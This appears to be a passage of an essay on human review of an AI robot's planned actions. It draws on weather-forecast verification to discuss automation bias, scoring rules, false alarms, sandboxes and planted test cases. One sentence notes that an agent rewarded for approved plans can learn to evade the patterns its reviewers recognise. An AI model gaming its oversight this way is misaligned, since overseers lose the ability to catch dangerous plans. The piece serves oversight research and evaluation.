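More information does not necessarily solve this problem. In an experiment published in 1993, Heideman and colleagues varied how much information weather forecasters received and found that extra information raised their confidence more than their skill.

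A reviewer given the video, a graph of the child's distance, a table of events and 20 alternative futures could feel much surer of the verdict without being much more likely to see the danger. Developers should therefore check whether each addition to a review display helps reviewers stop more of the dangerous plans.

### Relying too much on the guidance

As models improve, forecasters have less reason to question them. Stuart and colleagues credit Leonard Snellman, a US forecaster, with first describing this growing reliance on models, in 1977. He called it "meteorological cancer". He worried that forecasters would stop practising meteorology, pass on what the computer produced, and become unable to step in when it was wrong.

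The long-term record gives only indirect evidence on whether he was right. From 1993 to 2012, the forecasters' yearly scores for heavy rain were strongly correlated with those of the two US models (0.91 and 0.88). That could be because the forecasters depended heavily on the models, or because rain was easier for everyone to predict in some years than in others.

But the forecasters' lead over the European model nearly doubled between 2008 and 2012, which would be hard to explain if they had been passing the guidance on without thinking. Novak and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to a policy of starting from the best guidance available and changing it only when confident. They also repeat a warning from the meteorologist Lance Bosart that forecasters may lose the ability to recognise bad guidance as automation spreads.

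In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested how people rely on automated aids. Students did a simulated flying task that involved watching a set of gauges, and some of the students had an aid that told them when something needed attention. The aid was usually right, but it missed a few events that the gauges showed clearly. Students with the aid responded to 59% of these events, while students without it responded to 97%. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed the advice about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

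The students had little experience, so experts might do better. Still, the experiment closely resembles a review in which software marks the dangerous rollouts. If the software marks nothing, the reviewer may stop looking and miss a child who is plainly visible on the screen. To guard against this, the reviewer could record a verdict before seeing the software's risk score.

In the hurricane results, forecasters had the opposite problem of relying too little on good guidance. For Hurricane Isaias in October 2026, EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026) reports that forecasters moved their predicted track only part of the way towards DeepMind's two days before landfall. In *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026), Michael Lowry, WPLG Local 10's hurricane specialist, describes DeepMind's forecast for this storm as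 another big success.

Hurricane Melissa in 2025 was a better example of human judgement. The models disagreed widely about its track, but slides from NOAA, the US government's weather and ocean agency, show that the official forecast made four days before landfall was off by only about 20 km. DeepMind's forecasts for Melissa were as good as the official ones or slightly better overall, so the human forecasters did not clearly improve on the best computer guidance.

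How much forecasters should trust computer guidance depends on its quality, which can change within a year. For an AI agent, the quality of predictions could change with every software update. A reviewer who still judges the agent by last month's world model may reject good predictions from the new one or miss a new fault.

### When intuition can be trained

Experienced forecasters often rely on intuition, as when they sense that a storm looks wrong before they can explain why. In 2009, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein published a paper on when such intuition deserves trust. Klein had spent years studying experts with good intuition, such as firefighters, and Kahneman had studied the errors that experts make. They agreed that intuition deserves trust only if the situation contains regular patterns that a person could learn, and the person has had enough practice, with quick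 and clear feedback, to learn them. They also agreed that feeling confident is not a reliable sign of being right.

Everyday weather forecasting meets both conditions fairly well. The atmosphere follows the same physical laws every year, and a forecaster who predicts tomorrow's temperature finds out tomorrow whether they were right. They get this feedback hundreds of times a year, whatever they decided. Forecasters get much less practice with rare events such as rapid intensification, which occurred only 23 times in the whole Atlantic in 2025.

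The kitchen reviewer can learn from some regular patterns, since children and hot water behave much the same from day to day, and most adults already know a lot about both. The world model's mistakes are harder to learn because they may change whenever developers retrain it. Weather forecasters have the same problem when a centre upgrades its models, but they can still compare each new version with the same atmosphere.

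Lack of feedback is a bigger problem. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 plans would end with the robot scalding a child, and that the reviewer catches 75% of these and wrongly stops 5% of the safe ones. The reviewer then stops 64 plans and never finds out that 49 of them were safe, because none goes ahead. Of the 936 plans that the reviewer approves, 931 go well and 5 end with a scalded child. The reviewer gets clear lessons about missed danger only from these five accidents, which the review is supposed to prevent.

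A reviewer who has approved hundreds of plans without an accident may conclude that their judgement is excellent, even though nearly all of those plans would have been safe without review. To learn to judge plans well, they would need practice on rollouts with known outcomes.

Weather forecasters have another advantage over reviewers because the atmosphere doesn't adapt to the people who predict it. An AI agent that developers reward for approved plans can learn to avoid the patterns that reviewers recognise, so a reviewer's intuition could stop working even after years of good feedback.

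### The cases for people and for automation

The Met Office argues that forecasting will still need people in the age of AI. Steve Ramsdale, its fellow in operational meteorology, makes the case for human expertise in *Beyond the forecast* (Ramsdale, 2026). In an earlier conference abstract, *Towards a Future Forecast Process*, he argues that effective decisions still need human intervention and intuition because forecast data are imperfect. He describes a future in which machine learning highlights possible hazards and meteorologists concentrate on those.

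The research Ramsdale describes is close to a review in which software picks the rollouts that a person sees. The research uses an archive of past severe weather warnings, so its software might not highlight a hazard that forecasters have always missed.

The Met Office's *AI in weather science* adds that meteorologists help people understand uncertainty and decide what to do. This is a strong argument for human forecasters, since an accurate forecast is of little use to someone who doesn't understand it, but it has less to do with finding errors. Kirstine Dale, the Met Office's chief AI officer, told AI Magazine (2026) that physics still matters because of rare extremes, but she was defending physics-based models rather than human review. A forecaster without one might miss the same extremes as the AI.

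The Met Office's *Confidence gap presents a potential challenge for AI weather forecasts* says that expert meteorologists will continue to fine-tune the details of forecasts. This work may not be worth much if it means moving a temperature by a degree, as Brooks's Forecaster A does.

The case for automation is that computer guidance keeps improving and costs less than a team of experts. Novak and colleagues found it hard to imagine that people would keep improving forecast accuracy as models and statistical corrections advanced, and the results for hurricane tracks in 2025 and 2026 largely support this view. In the 1990s, Brooks thought there was a significant chance that people would do little more than present forecasts within 20 years. That was too early, because forecasters at the National Hurricane Center still write the official forecast and still beat the older guidance when storms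 suddenly strengthen.

Stuart and colleagues describe a compromise in which the forecaster works like an airline pilot, letting the automatic system run most of the time and taking over at critical moments. This would suit the kitchen too, because people won't want to approve every trip from the hob to the sink. But pilots stay in practice by handling routine take-offs and landings and rehearsing emergencies in simulators. A kitchen reviewer who is called on only when a child may be in danger would get neither kind of practice unless the developer provided it.

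## Measuring whether the review works

A developer needs to score a reviewer's verdicts before training the reviewer or deciding whether the review is worth having. A badly chosen score can make a useless review look excellent, as meteorologists learned in 1884 from a set of tornado forecasts.

In the spring of 1884, John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, predicted twice a day whether conditions in each of 18 districts favoured tornadoes. More than 95% of his forecasts were correct. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) gives the combined counts.

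| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley forecast whether tornadoes would occur and was right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6%. G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a person who never forecast a tornado would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%. Finley's forecasts still contained information, because tornadoes occurred after 28% of his tornado forecasts and after less than 1% of the others.

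### Scores for yes-or-no verdicts

Gilbert's first alternative was the threat score, also called the critical success index, which leaves out the easy cases in which Finley correctly forecast no tornado. Finley scores 28/123, or 0.23. Gilbert then allowed for luck by removing the hits expected from 100 random tornado forecasts, about 1.8, which lowers Finley's score slightly, to 0.22.

The philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed J later the same year. He imagined that an infallible forecaster makes a fraction $i$ of the forecasts and a guesser makes the rest. If the guesser says "tornado" a fraction $q$ of the time, then

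$$\text{hit rate} = i + (1-i)\,q \qquad\qquad \text{false-positive rate} = (1-i)\,q$$

Subtracting the false-positive rate from the hit rate leaves $i$, so J is the share of forecasts that the infallible forecaster would have to make to match a given record. Finley's hit rate was 54.9% and his false-positive rate was 2.6%, so his J was 0.52. His record was about what one would expect if an infallible forecaster had made 52% of the forecasts and a guesser had made the other 48%.

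The false-alarm ratio is the share of flags that turn out to be wrong. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from an Australian weather research centre, gives Finley's as 72%. It is easy to confuse with the false-positive rate because both count the same 72 false alarms. The false-alarm ratio divides them by Finley's 100 tornado forecasts, while the false-positive rate divides them by the 2,752 cases without a tornado, which gives 2.6%. A developer who reports only the false-positive rate hides that most of the warnings were wrong, but reporting only the false-alarm ratio makes a useful forecaster look hopeless.

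All these scores depend on knowing what happened. Finley had more than 800 reporting stations but thought them too few to cover the districts, so some of his 72 false alarms may have been correct forecasts of tornadoes that nobody reported.

### Ten thousand plans

Suppose a kitchen robot proposes 10,000 plans, of which 100 would harm someone if carried out. The reviewer has a hit rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%. The table also shows the same reviewer's results when harm is ten times rarer.

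| | 100 harmful plans | 10 harmful plans |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 80 | 8 |
| Misses | 20 | 2 |
| False alarms | 495 | About 500 |
| Share of flags that are right | 14% | 1.6% |
| Critical success index | 0.13 | 0.016 |
| Accuracy | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Accuracy of flagging nothing | 99% | 99.9% |
| J | 0.75 | 0.75 |

With 100 harmful plans, the reviewer prevents 80 accidents but is still less accurate than someone who approves everything, and about six in seven flags are wrong. When harm becomes rarer, 98% of the flags are wrong, even though the reviewer is just as good at telling harmful plans from harmless ones. For 14% of flags to be correct again, the reviewer would have to cut the false-positive rate from 5% to about 0.5% while still catching the same share of harmful plans. In practice, that share would probably fall too, because people miss more targets when targets are rare.

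J stays at 0.75 in both columns, which makes it the best single score for comparing reviewers in kitchens with different amounts of danger. However, JWGFVR warns that J gives too much weight to the hit rate when events are rare. A second reviewer with a hit rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 20% also has a J of 0.75. With 100 harmful plans, this reviewer misses only 5 but stops 1,980 harmless ones. J rates the two reviewers equally because it counts one miss as being as bad as 99 false alarms, or 999 when there are only 10 harmful plans.

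Whether that trade-off is right depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. JWGFVR accepts that forecasters may deliberately predict a rare event too often when missing it would have serious consequences, as with fog at airports. Making 99 needless stops seems acceptable to prevent one child from being scalded by boiling water, but it is far too many to prevent a robot from dropping one biscuit. The developer should report the hit rate, the false-positive rate and how common harm is, and let readers weigh them.

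### Scoring probabilities

A reviewer can also give a probability of harm instead of a yes or no. The usual score for this is the Brier score, which meteorologists have used since 1950:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the reviewer gave to plan $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the plan would cause harm and 0 if not. Lower is better. If the reviewer uses a limited set of probabilities, the score splits into three parts:

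$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(p_k-\bar{y}_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(\bar{y}_k-\bar{y})^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

The sums run over groups of plans with the same stated probability $p_k$. Each group contains $n_k$ plans, of which a share $\bar{y}_k$ are harmful, and $\bar{y}$ is the harmful share of all plans. Reliability measures error in the stated probabilities, for example whether about 10% of the plans rated "10%" are harmful, so it should be small. Resolution measures how well the reviewer separates dangerous plans from safe ones, so it should be large. Uncertainty depends only on how common harm is.

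Suppose the reviewer in the first column of the table gives a probability of 30% to the 575 plans they would have flagged and 0.1% to the rest. The actual rates of harm are 13.9% and 0.2%. The reliability term is 0.0015, resolution is 0.0010 and uncertainty is 0.0099, so the Brier score is 0.0104. A person who says "1%" about every plan gets a better score, 0.0099, even though they can't tell harmful plans from harmless ones.

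The split shows that the reviewer is good at picking out dangerous plans but exaggerates the risk. A developer can fix that without retraining anyone, by having software convert "30%" to 14%, which improves the score to 0.0089. Software can't make a reviewer with no resolution better at telling dangerous plans from safe ones.

The Brier score also looks better when harm is rare. Someone who always says "0%" scores 0.01 when one plan in 100 is harmful and 0.001 when one in 1,000 is. A developer should therefore compare each score with what a constant forecast would get on the same plans.

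### The forecaster's dilemma

Even a sound score gives misleading results if people apply it only to disasters. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses the case to illustrate how the public tends to judge forecasts only after an extreme event. For forecasters who expect to be judged this way, always predicting calamity becomes a sensible strategy.

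The researchers showed this with 10,000 simulated outcomes. One forecaster made the best possible prediction each time, and an "extremist" added a large constant to that prediction.

| Mean squared error | All cases | Highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible forecast | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

Over all cases the extremist's error was about ten times as large, but on the extreme cases alone the extremist did better. The effect is strongest when outcomes are hard to predict. In simulations where the forecaster could predict most of the variation, the better forecast did better on the extreme cases too. A reviewer is therefore most at risk of being blamed unfairly for chance events, such as whether a child gets up from a chair.

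The Brier score makes the reason easy to see. If a reviewer believes that the chance of harm is $q$ but states $p$, their expected penalty is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)\,p^2$$

This is lowest when $p = q$, so the reviewer does best by reporting the probability they actually believe. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. If the developer scores only plans that ended in harm, the second term disappears and the penalty is lowest when $p = 1$, so the reviewer does best by predicting harm with certainty for every plan.

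An honest, well-calibrated forecast also tends to look too low when people check it only after something goes wrong. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday, after which everyone asks whether the forecast predicted the rush. Similarly, if a reviewer gives the pan plan a 2% risk on 1,000 occasions and the robot scalds a child on 20 of them, the reviewer was exactly right. But an investigator who opens only the 20 accident files will find a 2% estimate in each, so the reviewer will seem to have underestimated the risk.

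Accident records are a worse measure of a reviewer who can stop plans than tornado records are of a weather forecaster. A tornado that the forecaster predicted still appears in the records as a success, but an accident that the reviewer prevented does not appear at all. Every recorded accident therefore comes from a plan the reviewer approved, and a reviewer can guarantee a record without accidents only by never letting the robot move.

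Lerch and colleagues recommend sorting cases by the forecast instead of the outcome. The developer would take all the plans that the reviewer rated at 2% and count how many caused harm. A developer who mainly cares about extreme outcomes can use proper scores that emphasize them without discarding the ordinary cases. In the kitchen example, the developer could score the stated probability that the child comes within half a metre of the pan for every plan, whether or not it happened. When the researchers used a score of this kind in their simulation, the extremist came last again.

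Reviewers who give yes-or-no verdicts can also adjust them to raise their score. Someone scored on accuracy does best by flagging a plan only if harm is more likely than not, so they would approve a plan that they think has a 20% chance of scalding a child. Someone scored on J does best by flagging any plan that is riskier than average, which in the example above means any risk over 1%. Neither threshold depends on how bad a scald is. A developer who considers one scalding as bad as 10,000 needless stops should tell reviewers to flag any risk above about 1 in 10,000, and then score them on their misses and false alarms, counting each miss as 10,000 false alarms.

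### Whether people stop listening after false alarms

With six flags in seven wrong, the people who receive them might start to ignore them. The evidence from weather warnings is mixed.

Some of the evidence suggests that frequent false alarms can make people less responsive to warnings. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared areas of the United States between 1986 and 2004. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of past warnings had been false, after allowing for other differences such as the strength of the tornado. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) also concludes that warnings prompt less action when a hazard has had many false alarms.

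*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no such effect in a survey of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. The actual false-alarm ratio in respondents' counties did not predict whether they said they had taken protective action after a warning. On average, they estimated the ratio at 39%, when the true average for their counties was about 87%. Those who believed false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to report taking action.

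The survey relied on people's memories of what they did, which are less reliable than counts of deaths and injuries. It also provides little evidence about places with few false alarms, because about 30% of the participants lived in counties where every recent warning had been false. On the other hand, areas with many false alarms may differ from others in ways that Simmons and Sutter could not measure. An earlier survey by Joseph Trainor and colleagues found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves, even though they also had little idea of the true false alarm ratio.

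Experiments avoid some of these problems. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) used a road-salting task like the one in their 2012 experiments and varied how often the advice to salt was a false alarm. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, the 354 participants showed a significant cry-wolf effect of moderate size. Together, the studies suggest that false alarms reduce trust, but not so much that a review with many of them is pointless.

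People probably tolerate false alarms less in the kitchen than in tornado warnings. At the rates in the first column of the table, a household that runs ten plans a day would see about four stops a week, and only about one every two weeks would be justified. If the owner can override the reviewer with a tap on a screen, they'll get used to doing so. The record of people approving coding agents' requests suggests that a reviewer who receives flags from an automated checker will also get used to overriding them.

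Stating the probability seems to help. In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, an experiment on forecasts in a decision game, probabilities were better at getting people to take precautions than flat recommendations, which suffered more from the cry-wolf effect because they sounded certain. Giving both kept most of the benefits of each. Someone who reads "14% chance of a scald: stop" has no reason to feel misled when six out of seven such plans would have been safe.

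### The outcomes of stopped plans

A stopped plan never runs, so the reviewer gets no feedback on it and the developer can't score the verdict. Lerch and colleagues mention a similar difficulty in marketing, where a sales forecast can influence which products a company develops and so change the result it was meant to predict.

A developer who has only the log of approved plans can't tell whether the reviewer is useless or excellent. In the first column of the table, the developer would know that the robot carried out 9,425 plans and that 20 of them hurt someone, but not how many of the 575 rejected plans would have been harmful. If none of them were, the reviewer has a hit rate of 0% and a J slightly below 0. If all of them were, the hit rate is 97% and J is 0.97.

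For the approved plans, a developer should record not only accidents but also near misses, such as a child passing within half a metre of the pan. Near misses happen more often than accidents and provide much of the same information.

One way to fill the gap is to run the stopped plans in a sandbox, which is a simulation or a copy of the environment where the plans can do no harm. This is fairly easy for software agents. If a reviewer stops a command because it might delete a customer's records, the developer can run it on a copy of the database and count the records afterwards. For the kitchen robot, the sandbox could be a physics simulator, or a test kitchen with cold water and a dummy on wheels.

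A sandbox is biased because it leaves things out. Suppose it reproduces the harm in only 60% of the plans that would have caused it. Of the reviewer's 80 hits, 32 would then look like false alarms, and the estimated hit rate would fall from 80% to 71%. The reviewer would seem too cautious, and the developer might tell them to relax. The sandbox should also be independent of the world model that made the rollouts. If neither includes wet floors, a plan that is dangerous on a wet floor will look safe in both.

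*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* observes that researchers often use only resettable environments to test whether agents can recover from errors and whether anyone can verify what the agents did. Physical systems add faulty sensors, wear and consequences that nobody can undo. A sandbox result is therefore better evidence about digital mistakes, such as deleting a file, than about physical ones, such as spilling a pan.

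### Replays and planted dangers

Another option is to give reviewers old cases with known outcomes. The idea dates from the arguments over Finley. According to Murphy, the meteorologist H. A. Hazen proposed in 1892 that a forecaster use current methods to predict the weather again from an earlier period's maps, to test whether forecasting had improved.

A replay takes few resources, and many reviewers can judge the same plans. Its main bias comes from the archive, which contains only plans that went ahead. If a reviewer was at work when those plans ran, the accidents in the archive are the ones that reviewer missed, so they're probably harder to spot than average. A new reviewer who catches 60% of them may be better than the old one, but that 60% doesn't estimate the share of all harmful plans the new reviewer would catch. Plans from before the review began don't have this problem. Other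 biases inflate the hit rate. Reviewers may have heard about a famous accident, and whoever selects the cases knows how they ended and may pick ones that look obvious in hindsight.

The archive will also contain a different share of harmful plans than real life, so the developer has to recalculate the false-alarm ratio and the accuracy for the true share. The difference alone doesn't distort the hit rate, which is measured only on harmful plans, or the false-positive rate, which is measured only on harmless ones. If half of the replayed plans are harmful, 94% of the flags from the reviewer with an 80% hit rate and a 5% false-positive rate will be correct, compared with 14% in real use.

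The third option is to plant known harmful plans among the real ones and count how many the reviewer stops. Airports similarly project images of fake weapons onto X-rays of real luggage. The coding-agent test that Hyrax described also used commands known to be dangerous. Planted plans measure the hit rate directly, during ordinary work and with the usual boredom. The software has to block a planted plan if the reviewer approves it.

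Planted plans are usually too easy. Their designers can only plant dangers they've thought of, and a staged clip may look different from a real one. Adding 100 of them to the 10,000 plans would also double the share of harmful plans from 1% to about 2%, and people find more targets when targets are common. Both problems make reviewers look better than they are. Planted plans can also make review less safe, because a reviewer who expects tests may see a child in front of the robot and assume the plan is a test.

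These methods measure the reviewer, but they don't show whether the rollouts help. To test that, a developer needs to randomly assign reviewers to two groups, one that sees the proposed plan and the current scene, and one that also sees the rollout. *WAtcher* made this comparison for an automated checker, which did better with a predicted future than without one.

The developer should choose harmful plans for the test by what happened in reality or in an independent sandbox. If the developer chooses them by looking for rollouts that show an accident, the test will leave out every danger that the world model failed to predict, and so overstate how well the group with rollouts performs. Suppose that rollouts show 60% of real dangers, and reviewers catch 90% of those but only 30% of the others. A test made up of visible dangers would give a hit rate of 90%, while the true rate is 66%. Recording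 how long each group takes would also help, since a group that gains five points by spending twice as long might have gained as much by spending the extra time studying the plan.

### How many harmful plans a test needs

The most common mistake is using too small a test. If a reviewer stops 16 of 20 harmful plans, the measured hit rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. With 80 out of 100, the range is still 71% to 87%. Finley's hit rate was based on 51 tornadoes, so the true rate could have been anywhere from about 41% to 68%. JWGFVR advises putting error bounds on all scores, especially for rare events.

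To tell apart two reviewers with true hit rates of $p_1$ and $p_2$, each has to judge roughly

$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

harmful plans. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For hit rates of 80% and 90%, it comes to 7.85 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 200 harmful plans each. The same number applies to a comparison of reviewers with and without rollouts.

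The cost depends on how those 200 plans reach the reviewer.

| Share of plans that are harmful | Plans each reviewer has to judge | Time at eight seconds per plan |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (a test with many planted plans) | 2,000 | 4.4 hours |
| 1% | 20,000 | 44 hours |
| 0.1% | 200,000 | 444 hours |

A developer can save time by making harmful plans common in the test, but this inflates the hit rate. A reasonable compromise is to compare reviewers or displays in a large test with many planted harmful plans, then plant a few in everyday work to see how far the hit rate drops.

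Having both reviewers judge the same plans also helps, as long as they tend to miss the same ones. If both miss the same 8% of harmful plans, the weaker reviewer alone misses another 12%, and the stronger alone misses another 2%, about 110 harmful plans are enough. Measuring the false-positive rate is much easier because safe plans are plentiful. A thousand of them are enough to measure a rate of 5% to within about 1.4 percentage points.

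Adding more people to a study doesn't make up for having too few plans. The 93 people in *PerceptTwin* judged only five plans, so we can learn little from the results about how people would do on a sixth, even though we learn much about how they see those five.

### How forecasters get to know a model

Experts rely only partly on formal scores when deciding what to trust. For *Forecaster perspectives on model quality and verification at the Norwegian Meteorological Institute*, Remes, Køltzow and colleagues (2026) held workshops with 50 forecasters in Tromsø, Bergen and Oslo. The forecasters said they learned a model's faults mainly on shift, by repeatedly comparing its output with the weather. They also talked to colleagues about past cases, went to training sessions, and read verification reports.

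The forecasters were more confident than doubtful in 81% of their comments about how well the models handled different kinds of weather, and 60% of the comments were negative. They thought the models were poor at fog and made the coldest winter nights too warm. Several of these complaints match faults that earlier studies had measured, which suggests that experience teaches people where a model goes wrong. But each workshop opened with a presentation of the latest verification results, so some of the agreement may have come from that presentation. Remes and colleagues did not test whether the forecasters' opinions were accurate.

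The researchers also asked the forecasters in Bergen and Oslo what it would take to trust AI forecasts as much as traditional ones. The forecasters wanted the AI models compared with observations and existing models using standard methods, with results at least as good as the existing models'. They wanted case studies of rare and extreme weather, information about the training data and whether it included extremes, and forecasts that made physical sense. They also wanted to run the AI models alongside the old ones for at least 6 to 12 months, to see them in many kinds of weather and notice faults that don't show up in a summary score.

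A robot developer could copy the parallel test. A new world model would predict the result of every plan the robot carries out, while the reviewers kept using the old one. The developer could then compare each prediction with a recording of what happened, without needing a sandbox. This would test the world model but not the reviewers, and only on plans that someone considered safe enough to run. A company that updates its model every month would replace each version before its test had finished, so it would need a fixed set of dangerous test cases to run on every version.

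The forecasters' other requests were mostly for practical help. One wanted to "look up weather situations and how the models have previously performed" in similar cases. Others suggested software that would automatically send them a comparison of their past forecasts with what happened. The forecasters also noted that the institute mostly checks its orange and red warnings, and asked it to check the milder yellow ones too.

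All three would be useful in the kitchen. A reviewer looking at a child near a cupboard door could call up the last 50 rollouts with a similar scene and see how often the world model lost track of the child. The reviewer could also get a weekly list of their verdicts and the outcomes, including sandbox results for the plans they stopped. And the developer could check a random sample of the plans the reviewer approved without hesitation, since a reviewer who has stopped paying attention would also approve plans that way.
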